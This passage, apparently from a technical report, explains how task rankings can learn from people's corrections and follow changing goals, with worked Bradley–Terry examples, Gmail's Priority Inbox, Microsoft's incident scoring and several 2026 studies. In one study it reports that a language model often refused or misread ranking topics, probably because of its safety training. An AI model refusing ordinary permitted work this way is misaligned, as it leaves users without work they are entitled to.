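The scheduler first produces a batch of schedules, aiming to complete as many goals as possible. The user compares random pairs of these schedules, marking one as better or both as equally good. The scheduler fits a scoring function to the answers and uses it to plan a new batch for the user to compare. The user can stop whenever the schedules are good enough.

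Questions that compare whole schedules can reveal preferences about timing that a comparison of two tasks would miss. In Dann and colleagues' example, a household robot can finish the dishes by 9:30 and the vacuuming by 10:30, or the vacuuming by 9:45 and the dishes by 10:15. Someone who needs clean plates for breakfast prefers the first schedule, while someone who wants everything done as soon as possible prefers the second. These two people might give the same answer if asked only whether the dishes matter more than the vacuuming.

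In tests with simulated users who gave different goals different weights, about 80 comparisons were enough for the scheduler to match one given the weights from the start. When the weights depended on one of three situations, such as the weather, it took about 250 comparisons, and a small gap remained. Performance barely dropped until 10–15% of the answers were wrong.

When the simulated users cared about speed, asking 100 questions at a time before replanning worked much worse than asking 5 or 25. Dann and colleagues suggest this was probably because the first schedules were nearly all slow, so the users were comparing one bad schedule with another and their early answers gave little information about what a good one looked like. A team that has just changed its goal should likewise ask a few questions, re-rank and ask again, because its old ranking may put few of the right items near the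 top.

Dann et al. also tested the scheduler with ten people, all colleagues or students with a computing background. It controlled a character in a simplified version of the video game *Super Mario World*, where the possible aims included finishing the level, finding a secret area and collecting coins. Each person judged two rounds of ten pairs, which took less than five minutes in total. All ten preferred the schedules based on their judgements over the original ones, seven of them strongly. The second round brought no noticeable improvement.

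The original schedules ignored personal preferences, so they were easy to beat. People's preferences were also simple, with most caring a lot about finishing the level. People judged each pair in under 15 seconds because each result was only a few numbers. If a security incident takes three minutes to understand, judging 20 pairs of new incidents takes two hours.

### Choosing the questions

When each answer takes minutes, it is worth choosing questions whose answers are hard to predict. If the team is 99% sure which of two answers the manager will give, her answer yields on average 0.08 bits of information, compared with one bit if both answers are equally likely.

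Suppose the team knows only that a break-in counts for between 40 and 200 points and a lost customer for 10. Asking the manager to rank a security hole with a 1% chance of a break-in against a billing fault with a 90% chance of losing a customer is pointless, because the hole would come first only if a break-in counted for more than 900 points. A hole at 5% and a fault at 60% would rank equally if a break-in counted for 120 points, the middle of the range. Either answer to that question halves the range, and three more well-chosen pairs would narrow it to a width of 10 points.

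Pairs with close scores are not always worth asking about. The two items may matter equally, in which case the answer will be close to random. If a team does ten items a week, the order of the tenth and eleventh affects what gets done that week, but the order of the 150th and 151st does not. A question is even more useful if its answer changes the value assigned to a break-in, because that moves every security item in the queue. The best questions are therefore those whose answers are uncertain and would affect the team's work. A team can find them by checking how this week's ten items would change under each possible answer.

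*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani et al., 2024) describes a different method, which chooses all the questions before anyone answers. In each question, a reviewer ranks a small set of items, and the method picks the sets using only the items' features. A model learns from a comparison only about the features in which the items differ. Items A and B differ in both revenue and security, so comparing them shows how the reviewer trades one off against the other, whereas comparing two items with equal security exposure gives no information about how much security matters. The method looks for a mixture of sets whose differences together cover all the features and their combinations well. It does this by representing the differences as a matrix and maximising its determinant, which is known as a D-optimal design.

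There are about 17 trillion ways to choose a set of ten items from 100, far too many to check. The algorithm therefore examines a random sample of sets at each step and adds weight to the most informative one it finds.

Thekumparampil and colleagues tested the method on collections of questions with up to 100 candidate answers each, to be ranked by relevance. With simulated reviewers, the method put fewer pairs in the wrong order than random selection or selection by clustering on all three collections. This test favoured the method because the simulated reviewers behaved exactly as the fitted model assumes. On two collections with real relevance rankings, the method again beat random selection for every set size tried.

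Larger sets of items also gave better results. A reviewer who orders ten items settles 45 pairs. But the rankings behind these results were already stored in the data, so no reviewer had to rank items during the experiments. Thekumparampil and colleagues note that people can't judge large numbers of options well.

The method chooses its questions without using earlier answers, so it can't focus on close pairs as the 120-point question does. But a team can send out all the questions at once, which is useful if reviewers take days to reply. The analysis also indicates why a full order requires so many answers. Under its error bound, halving the difference in score between two items roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to order them with the same confidence.

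For security alerts, there is little evidence that choosing which questions to ask saves work. Ndichu and colleagues list a 2022 study by Kim and Dán that asked for feedback on the alerts most important to a decision and reported a threefold gain in label efficiency. At that rate, roughly 100 chosen labels would replace 300, but the study was a simulation. Dann and colleagues chose their pairs at random and found that this worked surprisingly well. Random selection is a reasonable start for a team with a few features, and it sometimes reveals a problem that the current model would never have flagged as uncertain.

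Asking people to judge groups of tasks also saves time. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of security events so that analysts label a whole group instead of each event. In its evaluation, this cut the analysts' workload by more than 90%. Grouping is riskier for priorities than for detection, because the same flaw on a drug pump and on a canteen screen may look technically identical. The groups must therefore reflect what each machine is for.

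### Whom to ask

Ndichu and colleagues report that security analysts and their managers have been found to disagree about priorities. This is probably partly because they see different things. For example, an analyst knows which alerts turn out to be unimportant, while a manager knows which customer is about to leave. It makes sense to ask analysts what an alert is likely to lead to, and to ask whoever is accountable for the outcome how much it matters.

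Pooling everyone's answers can hide a disagreement. Suppose the managers think a break-in counts for 120 points and the analysts think it counts for 60. When comparing A and B, whose order changes at 80 points, the managers pick A and the analysts pick B. If the answers split evenly, a model fitted to all of them rates the two items as equally important, which neither group believes. The largest group of respondents may also dominate the fitted ranking. If four analysts answer 50 questions each and one manager answers ten, the manager supplies less than 5% of the data, regardless of her authority.

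A team should therefore store each person's role with their answer, and fit a separate model for each role before combining them. Gombolay and colleagues mention an early autopilot that learned a separate model for each pilot, because pilots flew the same route differently. Separate models work when each person has their own cockpit or inbox. A shared queue needs one order, so there they can only show where the groups differ. They can usefully produce a short list of items that would be in this week's top ten under the managers' values but not under the analysts'. Someone with the authority to set the aim can then decide about those items.

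Repeating a few questions helps to distinguish disagreement from carelessness. If analysts contradict the managers but give the same answers a week later, they hold a different view. If they contradict themselves, the two tasks may have nearly equal priority, or the analysts may be tired. Ndichu and colleagues cite interviews in which analysts said their decisions got worse under constant false alarms, so the end of a long shift is a bad time to ask.

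### Answers that arrive late

Reviewers are often the same people who do the work, so questions for them have to wait in a queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system in which a language model answers questions and can pass any of them to a human expert. The system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it passes the question to the expert, and only after the expert responds.

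Asking therefore takes up the expert's time and delays every later request. In the main simulations, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 for each round a request waits. The expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds, so a request takes about three rounds if the queue is empty and about 23 if seven others are ahead of it. With these penalties, asking is never worthwhile when an answer has more than a 69% chance of being right, even if the expert is idle. As the queue grows, the best policy is to ask only about answers that are increasingly likely to be wrong.

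Learning complicates this because a system that relies on its first few results may classify a certain kind of answer as reliable and stop asking about it, so it never receives the reviews that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy compatible with the evidence, so the system asks more often while it has few reviews. In simulations based on mathematical and medical questions, this worked better than relying on the averages so far. Taking the queue into account generally helped a great deal when experts were slow, and made no difference when they answered before the next question arrived.

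A team that asks only about items near the top of a ranking falls into the same trap, because it never learns that it undervalues something at the bottom. However, the simulations assume that experts are always right and that a correct answer stays correct. A judgement about priorities can become outdated before the team uses it. If the team sends a question on Monday and the breach happens on Tuesday, the manager's answer on Wednesday will reflect the new priorities, but a colleague's answer from Monday will reflect the old ones. The team should record when each person made their judgement, and withdraw questions that no longer affect any decision so that reviewers don't spend time on them.

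## Turning corrections into a new order

The manager's answer on Wednesday amounts to one line of data: item A goes before item B. Many different weights would satisfy it, so the team needs a rule for choosing among them. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It allows for inconsistent people by predicting only how likely each answer is:

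probability that i goes before j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of j − score of i))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of coming first. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The probability never reaches 100%, so the lower-scored item always has some chance of coming first.

### One correction, step by step

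The software team's weights are still 1.0 for revenue and 0.2 for security exposure. Item A scores 0.38 and item B scores 0.82, which gives the manager a 39% chance of putting A first. She does so anyway, and the program moves the weights in the direction that makes her answer more likely:

new weights = old weights + step size × (1 − predicted probability) × (features of A − features of B)

The program updates the weights with a gradient step. A's features minus B's are −0.6 for revenue and +0.8 for security. With a step size of 0.5, the program multiplies these differences by 0.5 × 0.61, or about 0.30, and adds the results to the weights. The revenue weight falls to 0.82 and the security weight rises to 0.44. A now scores 0.56 and B 0.70, so B still ranks first.

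The predicted probability of her answer is now 47%, so if she gives it again, the second step is a little smaller. It brings both weights to about 0.66, so A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.59, which now puts A first.

With a step size of 2, one answer would have been enough to reach the new order, moving the weights to 0.27 for revenue and 1.17 for security. But an accidental click would have had the same effect. The rule is sensitive to mistakes at any step size, because less expected answers move the weights further. Other things being equal, an answer with a predicted probability of 5% moves them nineteen times as far as one with 95%. This is useful just after a goal change, when correct answers are unexpected, but the program can't distinguish those answers from mistakes.

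Both corrections also move items that the manager never looked at:

| Item | Revenue | Security exposure | Score at first | After one correction | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hole in the login page | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| B: billing fault | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| C: misspelt menu label | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| D: crash when exporting reports | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
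| E: weak encryption in an internal tool | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The first correction puts A ahead of D, and the second puts E ahead of D. The manager's answers don't imply the second change. They require only that the security weight be more than 0.75 times the revenue weight, while E overtakes D only above 0.83 times. A ratio of 0.8 would fit her answers and keep D ahead of E, so a good next question for her is whether D or E should rank higher.

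Item C is still last. If corrections keep favouring security, nobody may ever fix it. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) describes models that use pairwise comparisons to sort patients' messages to their doctors by urgency. It raises the same problem and suggests counting the time a message has already waited. The software team could likewise add waiting time as a third feature.

### When the update goes wrong

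The model can handle disagreement between people. If seven of ten managers put A before B, refitting on all ten answers leads to a score gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% predicted probability that A comes first. Unanimous answers are harder to handle because a wider gap always fits them better, so the weights would grow for as long as the program kept fitting. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for moving far from the previous weights.

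Some corrections have no effect. Suppose a hospital manager ranks a flaw in the drug pump above the same flaw in the canteen screen. If the features describe only the flaw, the two items have identical feature values, so the weights don't change. The team has to add a feature that distinguishes the devices. Logging corrections that had no effect is an easy way to find such gaps.

The scale of the features matters too, because the rule changes each weight in proportion to its feature. Suppose the team applies the same rule to the formula that multiplies predicted probabilities by points. The features are then A's 5% chance of a break-in and B's 40% chance of losing a customer, and the weights are 40 and 10 points. With a step size of 0.5, "A before B" raises the value of a break-in from 40 to 40.02 and cuts the value of a lost customer from 10 to 9.82. The manager presumably meant that break-ins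 matter more, but their value barely changes because the break-in probability is small. The team can rescale the features first, or use her answers to propose new points for her to approve.

### Gmail's shared and personal models

Google used the same logistic curve in Gmail's Priority Inbox, launched in 2010, to predict whether a user would act on a message. Opening the message, replying to it or marking it by hand counted as acting on it, if the user did so within a period of days. A message the user had no chance to see didn't count as ignored and had no effect on the weights.

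Each message updated the shared weights once and its recipient's personal weights once. Aberdeen and colleagues give the rule for the personal weights:

change in a weight = feature × error beyond a small tolerance ÷ (sum of squared features + 1 ÷ 2C)

The error is 1 − p if the user acted and −p if not, where p is the predicted probability. C reflects how much Google trusted the label. Google set it higher for manual corrections than for ordinary behaviour, higher for personal weights than for shared ones, and higher still for new users, whose models had to learn quickly.

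Suppose four features of a message each equal 1, the predicted probability is 30%, and the tolerance is 0.1. If the user opens the message, the error beyond the tolerance is 0.6. With C at 0.01, each of the four weights rises by 0.6 ÷ 54, or 0.011. If the user instead marks the message as important and C is 0.1, each weight rises by 0.6 ÷ 9, or 0.067, which is six times as much. These values are illustrative because Google published the rule but not its settings. Any team that mixes explicit corrections with clicks could also give the corrections a larger C.

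Gmail also kept a personal threshold, the score above which it labelled a message important. Users varied widely in how much important mail they wanted to see, and Google could not infer this from their behaviour. So when someone marked several messages as important, or several as unimportant, Gmail immediately shifted their threshold. This changed how many messages were labelled important, but not their order.

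On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the shared model alone was wrong 45% of the time. Personal weights reduced this to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%, so the simple thresholds helped about as much as the weights. These rates overstate ordinary mistakes, because people mostly mark messages that the program got wrong. Measured against users' actions instead, accuracy was about 80%. It was two or three percent higher among people who actively used Priority Inbox. Aberdeen and colleagues attributed this difference to how the mail was presented, which means the ranking raised its own measured accuracy by influencing what people did.

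About 2,000 Google employees with Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts. Takacsi-Nagy (2010), in *A Priority Inbox update*, reported a 15% saving for typical users compared with people who didn't use the feature. Neither figure comes from a randomised trial, and people who adopt such a feature may already handle email differently. The figures also don't measure whether people read the right messages first. Users complained that the feature learned too slowly, so Google made it react more strongly to manual corrections. Google also began showing a short reason for each important message.

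### What Google discloses about AI Inbox

Google's newer AI Inbox uses its Gemini language models to list suggested to-dos and topics to catch up on. In October, Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that Google was extending it to business accounts, but only for English-speaking users in the United States.

Google has disclosed much less about AI Inbox than about the old system. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, AI Inbox identifies important people from how often the user emails them, whether they are in the user's contacts, and what relationships it can infer from message text. It draws only on the main tab of the inbox and leaves out messages the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, according to Google's help page, *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*. Users can mark a to-do as done, remove it, or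 rate an item positively or negatively.

Google doesn't explain there whether a negative rating changes the order, how quickly, or for which other messages. None of the listed controls lets a user state a goal. Someone who moves from sales to security still has years of correspondence with customers, and if the ranking gives a lot of weight to frequent contact, it may keep treating those customers as important for some time. A negative rating on a customer's message could mean "not urgent", "wrong summary" or "I've changed jobs". Google may well handle these cases sensibly, but users can't check that from what it has published.

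### Votes on reasons, within limits

Microsoft's incident ranking takes a different route, in which customers would vote on a reason instead of comparing two incidents. Its score is a sum over the signals in an incident, and each signal contributes

rarity × expert multiplier × customer multiplier × repetition factor

In an incident of average size, the repetition factor is 1 for a signal that occurs once, 2 for one that occurs four times, and never more than 3. Microsoft's security researchers set the expert multiplier between 0.1 and 2. A signal with a rarity of 6.9 and an expert multiplier of 0.5 therefore adds about 3.5 points the first time it appears.

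The customer multiplier starts at 1 and stays between 0.5 and 2. Each vote to show a signal more often multiplies it by the sixth root of two, an increase of about 12%, and each vote to show the signal less often divides it by the same amount. Six votes in the same direction move the multiplier from 1 to a limit, and twelve move it from one limit to the other. The signal in the example adds 6.9 points at the upper limit and 1.7 points at the lower limit.

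This design suits changing priorities partly because votes beyond a limit have no effect. A customer who voted sixty times for a signal last year can still bring it back to neutral with six votes. A model that fits all sixty old comparisons equally would need far more new ones to make the same change. Freitas and colleagues also made the steps symmetrical, so a vote for a signal and a vote against it cancel out unless the multiplier has hit a limit in between.

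The limits also cap the damage from bad votes, such as those cast by an attacker or a tired analyst. Customers can at most double one incident's score and halve another's, so an incident that starts with more than four times the score of another will stay ahead of it however people vote. The same limits can also prevent votes from reflecting a real change in goals. If managers want to prioritize a class of incidents that now scores a fifth as much as the rest, voting can't move it to the top, and someone has to change the expert multipliers or add a fixed rule.

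A vote on a reason is also more specific than a Bradley–Terry update. When the software manager put A before B, the program raised the security weight and cut the revenue weight, though she had expressed no view on revenue. A vote for a signal changes only that signal's multiplier, but it can't mark one incident as more urgent than it looks.

Microsoft has built the customer multiplier but has not switched it on, so Freitas and colleagues measured agreement with experts using the ranking without it. There is no evidence yet that customers' votes would improve the order.

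### Ranking from a written goal

A team can use a language model to rank tasks without numerical weights. The managers write down what matters, and the model reads their text together with each item and scores or orders the items accordingly. When the managers edit the text, the next ranking uses the new version without retraining, which makes this approach attractive for priorities that change often. The evidence so far is mixed on whether the order then changes as the text specifies. It also comes from films and web search, where researchers have data, and mostly from models that are small or old by 2026 standards.

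In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting a written profile of someone's taste in films changes how films are ranked. They added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of a topic, then ranked the same 100 films, half of them on that topic, with the old and new profiles. They tested 94 topics, from "mystery" to "the dog dies", with ten users each. When a language model scored the films, asking for more of a topic moved films on that topic up on average for 89 of the 94 topics, and asking for less moved them down for 76.

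The shifts were small, however. The researchers measured how often a film on the topic ranked above one that wasn't. Asking for more films on the topic raised this by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for fewer lowered it by 2.7. The count of successes also leaves out another 53 topics that the model often refused or badly misread, probably because of its safety training. This matters for a security team because its queue is full of descriptions of attacks.

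A second kind of ranker did worse. It turned the profile and each film's description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranked films by how similar their embeddings were to the profile's. When the profile said the user did not want a topic, films on that topic tended to move up, by 4.7 points on average. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, positive or negative, makes the profile more similar to films about it. If a software team wrote "stop putting cosmetic bugs first" for such a ranker, it might rank those bugs even higher.

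Much of the weakness came from missing facts. When the researchers stated in each film's description whether the topic applied, the effect of asking for less of it grew from 2.7 to 16.8 points. Similarly, an instruction to "protect patient safety first" will do little if the ticket doesn't show that the machine is a drug pump. Rewriting the whole profile also worked better than adding a sentence at the end, possibly because the old text no longer contradicted the new. A team that keeps adding instructions to its statement of goals should therefore revise the whole statement from time to time.

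Scores can change a lot while the order barely changes. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) edited a profile to favor crime thrillers instead of romantic comedies, then had a fine-tuned language model rate 330 films. The average rating rose, but by about the same amount for romance, action and crime films. Crime films gained about four places out of 330, which was not statistically significant, and their share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

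Mamie and van den Bergh traced the failure to training. The model had learned to predict ratings from films that people had chosen to watch, so it had seen no poor matches between a person and a film. It could predict ratings well by learning that some people rate generously and some films are popular with everyone. The profile then affected how high all the ratings were but had little influence on which film came first. They recommend training on rankings that include films the person did not choose. A team faces the same problem if it trains a model to predict importance grades from tickets that somebody already thought worth grading.

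### Splitting the goal into questions

A team can catch both failures by testing a goal together with its opposite. If "security first" moves the login hole up, then "security last" should move it down. *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026) uses a benchmark that applies this test to web searches with conditions such as "for beginners" or "official sources only". The benchmark scores how far the right documents rise under the condition and fall under its reverse. Of the published results the paper cites, the highest score was 33.5, from the older model GPT-4o. Several ranking models scored below zero, which means the instruction moved documents the wrong way on balance.

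Ahmed and Al Musaddiq improved on this by breaking each request into a topic and separate conditions. A small model answers one narrow question about each, and the program multiplies the probabilities. With the same small model, this raised the score from 32.9 for a single combined question to 47.6. On a stricter measure, their full system scored 19.2, below GPT-4o's 32.1. They attribute this to the measure's use of raw scores, and get 67.0 when they compute it from positions in the list. Their explanation is somewhat convincing because a work queue depends on positions, but it relies on their own recalculation.

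When probabilities are multiplied, a condition that is unlikely to be met acts almost as a veto, which matters more in a work queue than in a search. Suppose the managers write "security first, but nothing that delays Friday's release". The model gives the login hole a 95% chance of being a serious security matter and a 10% chance of being fixable without delaying the release, for a product of 0.095. The weak encryption in the internal tool gets 90% and 80%, or 0.72, and ranks far higher. This near-veto is right for a search restricted to Spanish pages, but perhaps not for a hole that attackers are already using. Someone has to decide which conditions are vetoes and which are preferences.

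The program can also misread the text and invent a condition. Ahmed and Al Musaddiq consider this worse than missing one, because an invented condition can hide the only useful result. Their program therefore checks its list of conditions a second time, when it can remove conditions but not add them. A manager could do the same check in a minute by reading the list.

*PILOT* (2025), a set of controls for social media feeds, keeps the language model further from the ranking. The model helps people express what they want and suggests related terms, but it never scores or reorders posts. Each accepted preference goes into a visible list with a note of where it came from, and users can pause, edit or delete it. For a work queue, this looks like a sensible compromise. Managers can use ordinary language, and people can still inspect the rule that sorts the items. However, the rule can only use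 what somebody has already turned into a feature or keyword.

### Changing the order without disrupting the work

Even a correct update can disrupt work if the list changes while people are using it. In its guidelines for AI products, Microsoft tells designers to limit disruptive changes when they update a system's behaviour. For a work queue, the simplest measure is to leave items where they are once someone has started on them. A developer halfway through the billing fault should normally finish it, since switching wastes the time already spent. The team can also publish a new order once a day instead of after every click, with a list of the items that have entered or left the top ten.

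A margin prevents pointless swaps. After the first correction, A scored 0.56 and D 0.53. Another small update could easily reverse which score is higher, and a third could reverse it back. If the program swaps two items only when the gap exceeds 0.05, D stays ahead of A until there is better evidence. Nobody will notice the difference for items near the bottom.

Limiting the size of each step also delays real changes. If corrections could raise a weight by at most 10% a day, the team would need nine days to raise the security weight from 0.2 to 0.44, the effect of the manager's first answer. That limit is reasonable protection against a few careless clicks, but it is much too slow after a security breach. Such limits should apply only to weights that a program changes by itself, so that managers with the authority to set a new value can do so at once.

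Teams need to keep earlier versions so that they can undo any change. Microsoft saves each day's rarity table and expert multipliers as a numbered version, and the scoring service loads only an approved one. Freitas and colleagues explain that this helps protect against an attacker who floods customers' systems with a certain signal to lower its weight. Microsoft watches for sudden changes in how common signals are and in which ones contribute most to scores, and can go back to an earlier version if something looks suspicious.

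For written goals, the record should include the model version and the way the program presented each item as well as the text, because the same words may produce a different order if a supplier replaces the language model. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) recommends tying each past decision to the version of the policy and the evidence behind it. When managers edit the policy, the team can then rerun old cases under the new text to see which decisions would change. If a customer asks why her case waited in March, the team can answer using the policy in force at the time rather than a goal that managers adopted in April.

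Rolling back to an old version discards every good correction made since then along with the bad one. A better approach is to keep the corrections themselves and replay them without the mistake. Subtracting the mistaken step is inexact, because each step depends on the weights at the time. If the first "A before B" was a misclick and the second was genuine, subtracting the first step leaves a security weight of 0.41, while replaying the second from the original weights gives 0.44. The difference is small after two corrections but can add up over several hundred.

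## Adjusting the ranking when goals change

Replaying stored corrections gives the right order only if people's goals haven't changed since they made the corrections. After a goal change, some old corrections are wrong even though nobody made a mistake. The team can enter an announced change directly, but it has to infer unannounced preference drift from people's judgements.

### Entering an announced change

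Suppose that after the breach the team relies on corrections alone to update its weights. In its 400 old comparisons between security and revenue items, managers put security first 30% of the time, and from now on they do so 80% of the time. If every comparison counts equally, security needs 267 new comparisons to reach a majority, which takes 27 weeks at the usual ten a week. If a manager instead raises the value of a break-in from 40 points to 120, the ranking changes the same day.

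Waiting also wastes the managers' time, because they have to repeat a decision they have already made, ten answers a week.

If the team only edited the value, the next refit would pull it back down because the old comparisons are still in the data. The team should make the announced value the new starting point for fitting and exclude earlier comparisons that involve the changed trade-off. Comparisons between items with equal security exposure can stay.

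New comparisons can then refine the figure of 120. If reviewers keep favouring revenue, the program shouldn't quietly lower the figure again. Whoever set it should find out whether the managers announced a bigger change than they intended or the reviewers haven't accepted the decision.

### A change of target by dialogue

*HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) describes a prototype that lets managers change an objective in ordinary language. It surrounds a bank's loan-decision model with chat agents, one for each role, such as business manager, data scientist or auditor. In the demonstration, the business manager tells the system to stop favouring new customers and to minimise credit risk. The system records the new objective and opens a ticket for the data scientists, who train a new version of the model for the manager to approve.

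No bank used the prototype. The users were role-played from scripts, the training data came from a public set of 614 loan applications, and the researchers themselves judged that the system met all six of their design goals. The model also approves or refuses loans instead of ranking them. The demonstration shows that the steps can work together, but gives no evidence about how real managers would fare using the system.

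In the script, the data scientist adds the applicant's ZIP code to the model to reduce expected losses. The system shows the manager that this feature produced the improvement, and she wants to act fast, so she approves it. But ZIP codes can stand in for income or ethnicity, and ZIP code isn't on the bank's watch list of twelve sensitive attributes. Nobody notices the problem until a customer complains. The ethics manager then adds ZIP code to the list and has the model retrained without it.

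A team that keeps predictions separate from values can often avoid this risk by changing a value without retraining. If a new goal requires a new model, someone other than the manager in a hurry should check which features it uses. A software team can't rely on complaints to reveal problems, because customers rarely see where their bug is in the queue.

### Letting old judgements fade

Priorities drift without anyone announcing it, so the team needs a standing rule for how much old judgements count. A sliding window counts all judgements from a recent period equally and ignores older ones. Exponential discounting keeps every judgement but shrinks its weight by a constant factor each week.

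Suppose the managers' preferences changed four weeks ago without an announcement, and the team has since added 40 new comparisons to the same 400 old ones. If all 440 count equally, the new ones carry 9% of the weight. If a comparison's weight instead halves every four weeks, this week's ten count fully, and those from the three weeks before count 0.84, 0.71 and 0.59 each. The 40 new comparisons then add up to about 31, as do the 400 old ones, so the new ones carry half the weight. But the total weight falls from 440 comparisons to the equivalent of about 63.

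The table compares four rules at this point, when the managers actually put security first 80% of the time. About two-thirds of the time, chance moves the estimate by no more than the random error shown.

| Rule | Weight on new judgements | Total weight | Average estimate | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything equally | 9% | 440 | 35% | 2 points |
| Halve the weight every four weeks | 50% | 63 | 55% | 4 points |
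| Halve the weight every week | 94% | 20 | 77% | 7 points |
| Keep only the last four weeks | 100% | 40 | 80% | 6 points |

Rules that quickly discount old feedback adjust to the change sooner, but their estimates are noisier. Weighting all feedback equally gives a steady estimate that is 45 points too low. Halving the weight of feedback for each week of its age gives an estimate that is close on average, but chance alone can easily move it by seven points, and the order of the queue will change with it.

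The four-week window does best here only because it starts on the day of the change, a date the team wouldn't know. An eight-week window would give old and new judgements equal weight, as the four-week half-life does. Four weeks later, the window would have dropped the old judgements completely, while discounting would still give them a quarter of the weight. But a window counts a judgement fully one day and not at all the next, so the order can change on a day when nobody has decided anything.

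Both rules work badly for rare subjects. With a four-week half-life, a judgement made six months ago has about 1% of its original weight. If the team handles a data-protection request only twice a year, the managers' ranking of one request will have almost no effect by the time the next arrives. For such items, the team can use a much longer half-life, or reduce a judgement's weight only when newer judgements on the same trade-off arrive.

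A team can choose a half-life by testing several on its own records. With each one, it predicts each past week's comparisons from the earlier ones, then it keeps the half-life that predicted best overall. That half-life fits how fast preferences changed in the past, so it may not suit a sudden change.

### Watching for a change

The alternative is to keep old judgements at full weight until there are signs that priorities have changed. One simple way to detect a change is to count how often reviewers contradict the current ranking.

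Suppose reviewers judge ten randomly chosen pairs a week and normally contradict the ranking on 20% of them. An alarm set at five or more contradictions a week will go off by chance about once in 30 weeks. It will detect a large change that raises the contradiction rate to 50% within about two weeks on average, but will take nearly seven weeks to detect a modest change that raises the rate to 30%. Lowering the threshold to four reduces the wait for the modest change to about three weeks, but increases false alarms to about one every eight weeks.

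The pairs have to be chosen at random. A team that asks mostly about items with close scores should expect answers to contradict the ranking nearly half the time, even if priorities haven't changed.

Some methods restart after an alarm, discarding everything learned before the suspected change. With only ten comparisons a week, that is a drastic response to five surprising answers. Asking 20 more questions first takes little effort and will usually show whether the change was real.

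### How well discounting works

*Right Now, Wrong Then* tests discounting on language models. The method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers that someone has marked as better and worse. The adapted version gives each pair less influence the longer ago someone judged it.

One experiment spread 10,000 pairs over 100 time steps, with one automated judge labelling the early pairs and another the later ones. The discount factor of 0.95 per step halves a pair's weight about every 13.5 steps. If the second judge takes over at step 81, its pairs make up 20% of the data but receive about 65% of the weight.

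The researchers then checked how often each trained model agreed with the new preferences on unseen pairs. Discounting beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points when the change was recent and reversed most of the labels. It also helped when opinions moved gradually from typical American answers towards German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, reaching more than 60% accuracy compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the model's input instead of discounting made little difference.

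With no drift, the two methods did equally well. That result comes from thousands of pairs, and forgetting would probably reduce accuracy more for a team whose judgements add up to a weight of 63. However, in a smaller simulation with only eight weights to learn from 20 comparisons per step, any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy, which is encouraging for a team that has to guess the factor. A sliding window did about as well in the end but needed more training.

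The researchers created the drift in all of these tests by switching or blending sources of labels, so no person actually changed their mind. In one set of tests, they also calculated the discount factor from the date of the change, which a team facing unannounced drift wouldn't know.

### Stability without forgetting

A method can also appear to cope with changing goals without forgetting anything. In *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns*, Belmecheri, Aribi and colleagues (2022) tested AHPRank, a program that ranks patterns found in data, such as "people who buy bread also buy butter", by how interesting they are to a user. It weights seven statistical measures by how well each agrees with the user's answers.

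In the experiment, a program simulated the user, answering 20 questions. At first it ranked patterns by one measure and used the others only to break ties, much as a "security first" rule would. After five or ten questions, it switched to a weighted mix of all seven measures. AHPRank's accuracy held steady, while the rank correlation of an older method, RankingSVM, fell by 44%.

This is surprising, because AHPRank averages all answers equally. After ten old answers and ten new ones, the abandoned goal still has half the weight. One explanation is that the two goals sometimes produced nearly the same order. Elsewhere, the paper reports that both goals correlated almost perfectly with the same measure on one of the five datasets (0.98 and 0.99), so switching goals there can hardly have mattered.

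The program's ranking may also change little after any one answer. When Belmecheri and colleagues made 40% of the answers wrong (8 of 20), AHPRank's correlation with the user's true ranking fell only from 0.77 to 0.70, while RankingSVM's fell from 0.71 to 0.54. This stability protects against mistakes, but it may also make AHPRank slow to follow a similar number of correct answers. I wouldn't rely on this result for a team with 400 old comparisons on file.

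### Forgetting only what changed

Windows and discounting phase out all old feedback at the same rate, although a goal change rarely makes all of it outdated. After the breach, the managers care more about security, but they may trade revenue against waiting time exactly as before.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting selectively. Its program chooses among answers from different language models by predicting how a particular person would rate each one. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, based on how much similar evidence it has. Normally this uncertainty only shrinks, but here a surprisingly large error raises it again for similar cases, so the program tries more alternatives in those cases.

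An error is surprising if it exceeds a running average of that person's errors, which the program updates after each rating:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

If the average is 0.1 and the next error is 0.6, the average jumps to 0.45. The program can therefore react to a change after a single rating, but it reacts to a misclick in the same way. In the experiments, about 40% of interactions raised the uncertainty, so this signal is far too common to count as proof of drift. False alarms do more harm for a security team than for a chatbot, because trying an alternative means spending time on an incident that may not matter, rather than just giving a different answer.

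The main test used ratings that about 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models. After initial training, the researchers inverted every rating from some of these people, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. With half the people inverted, the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
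| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
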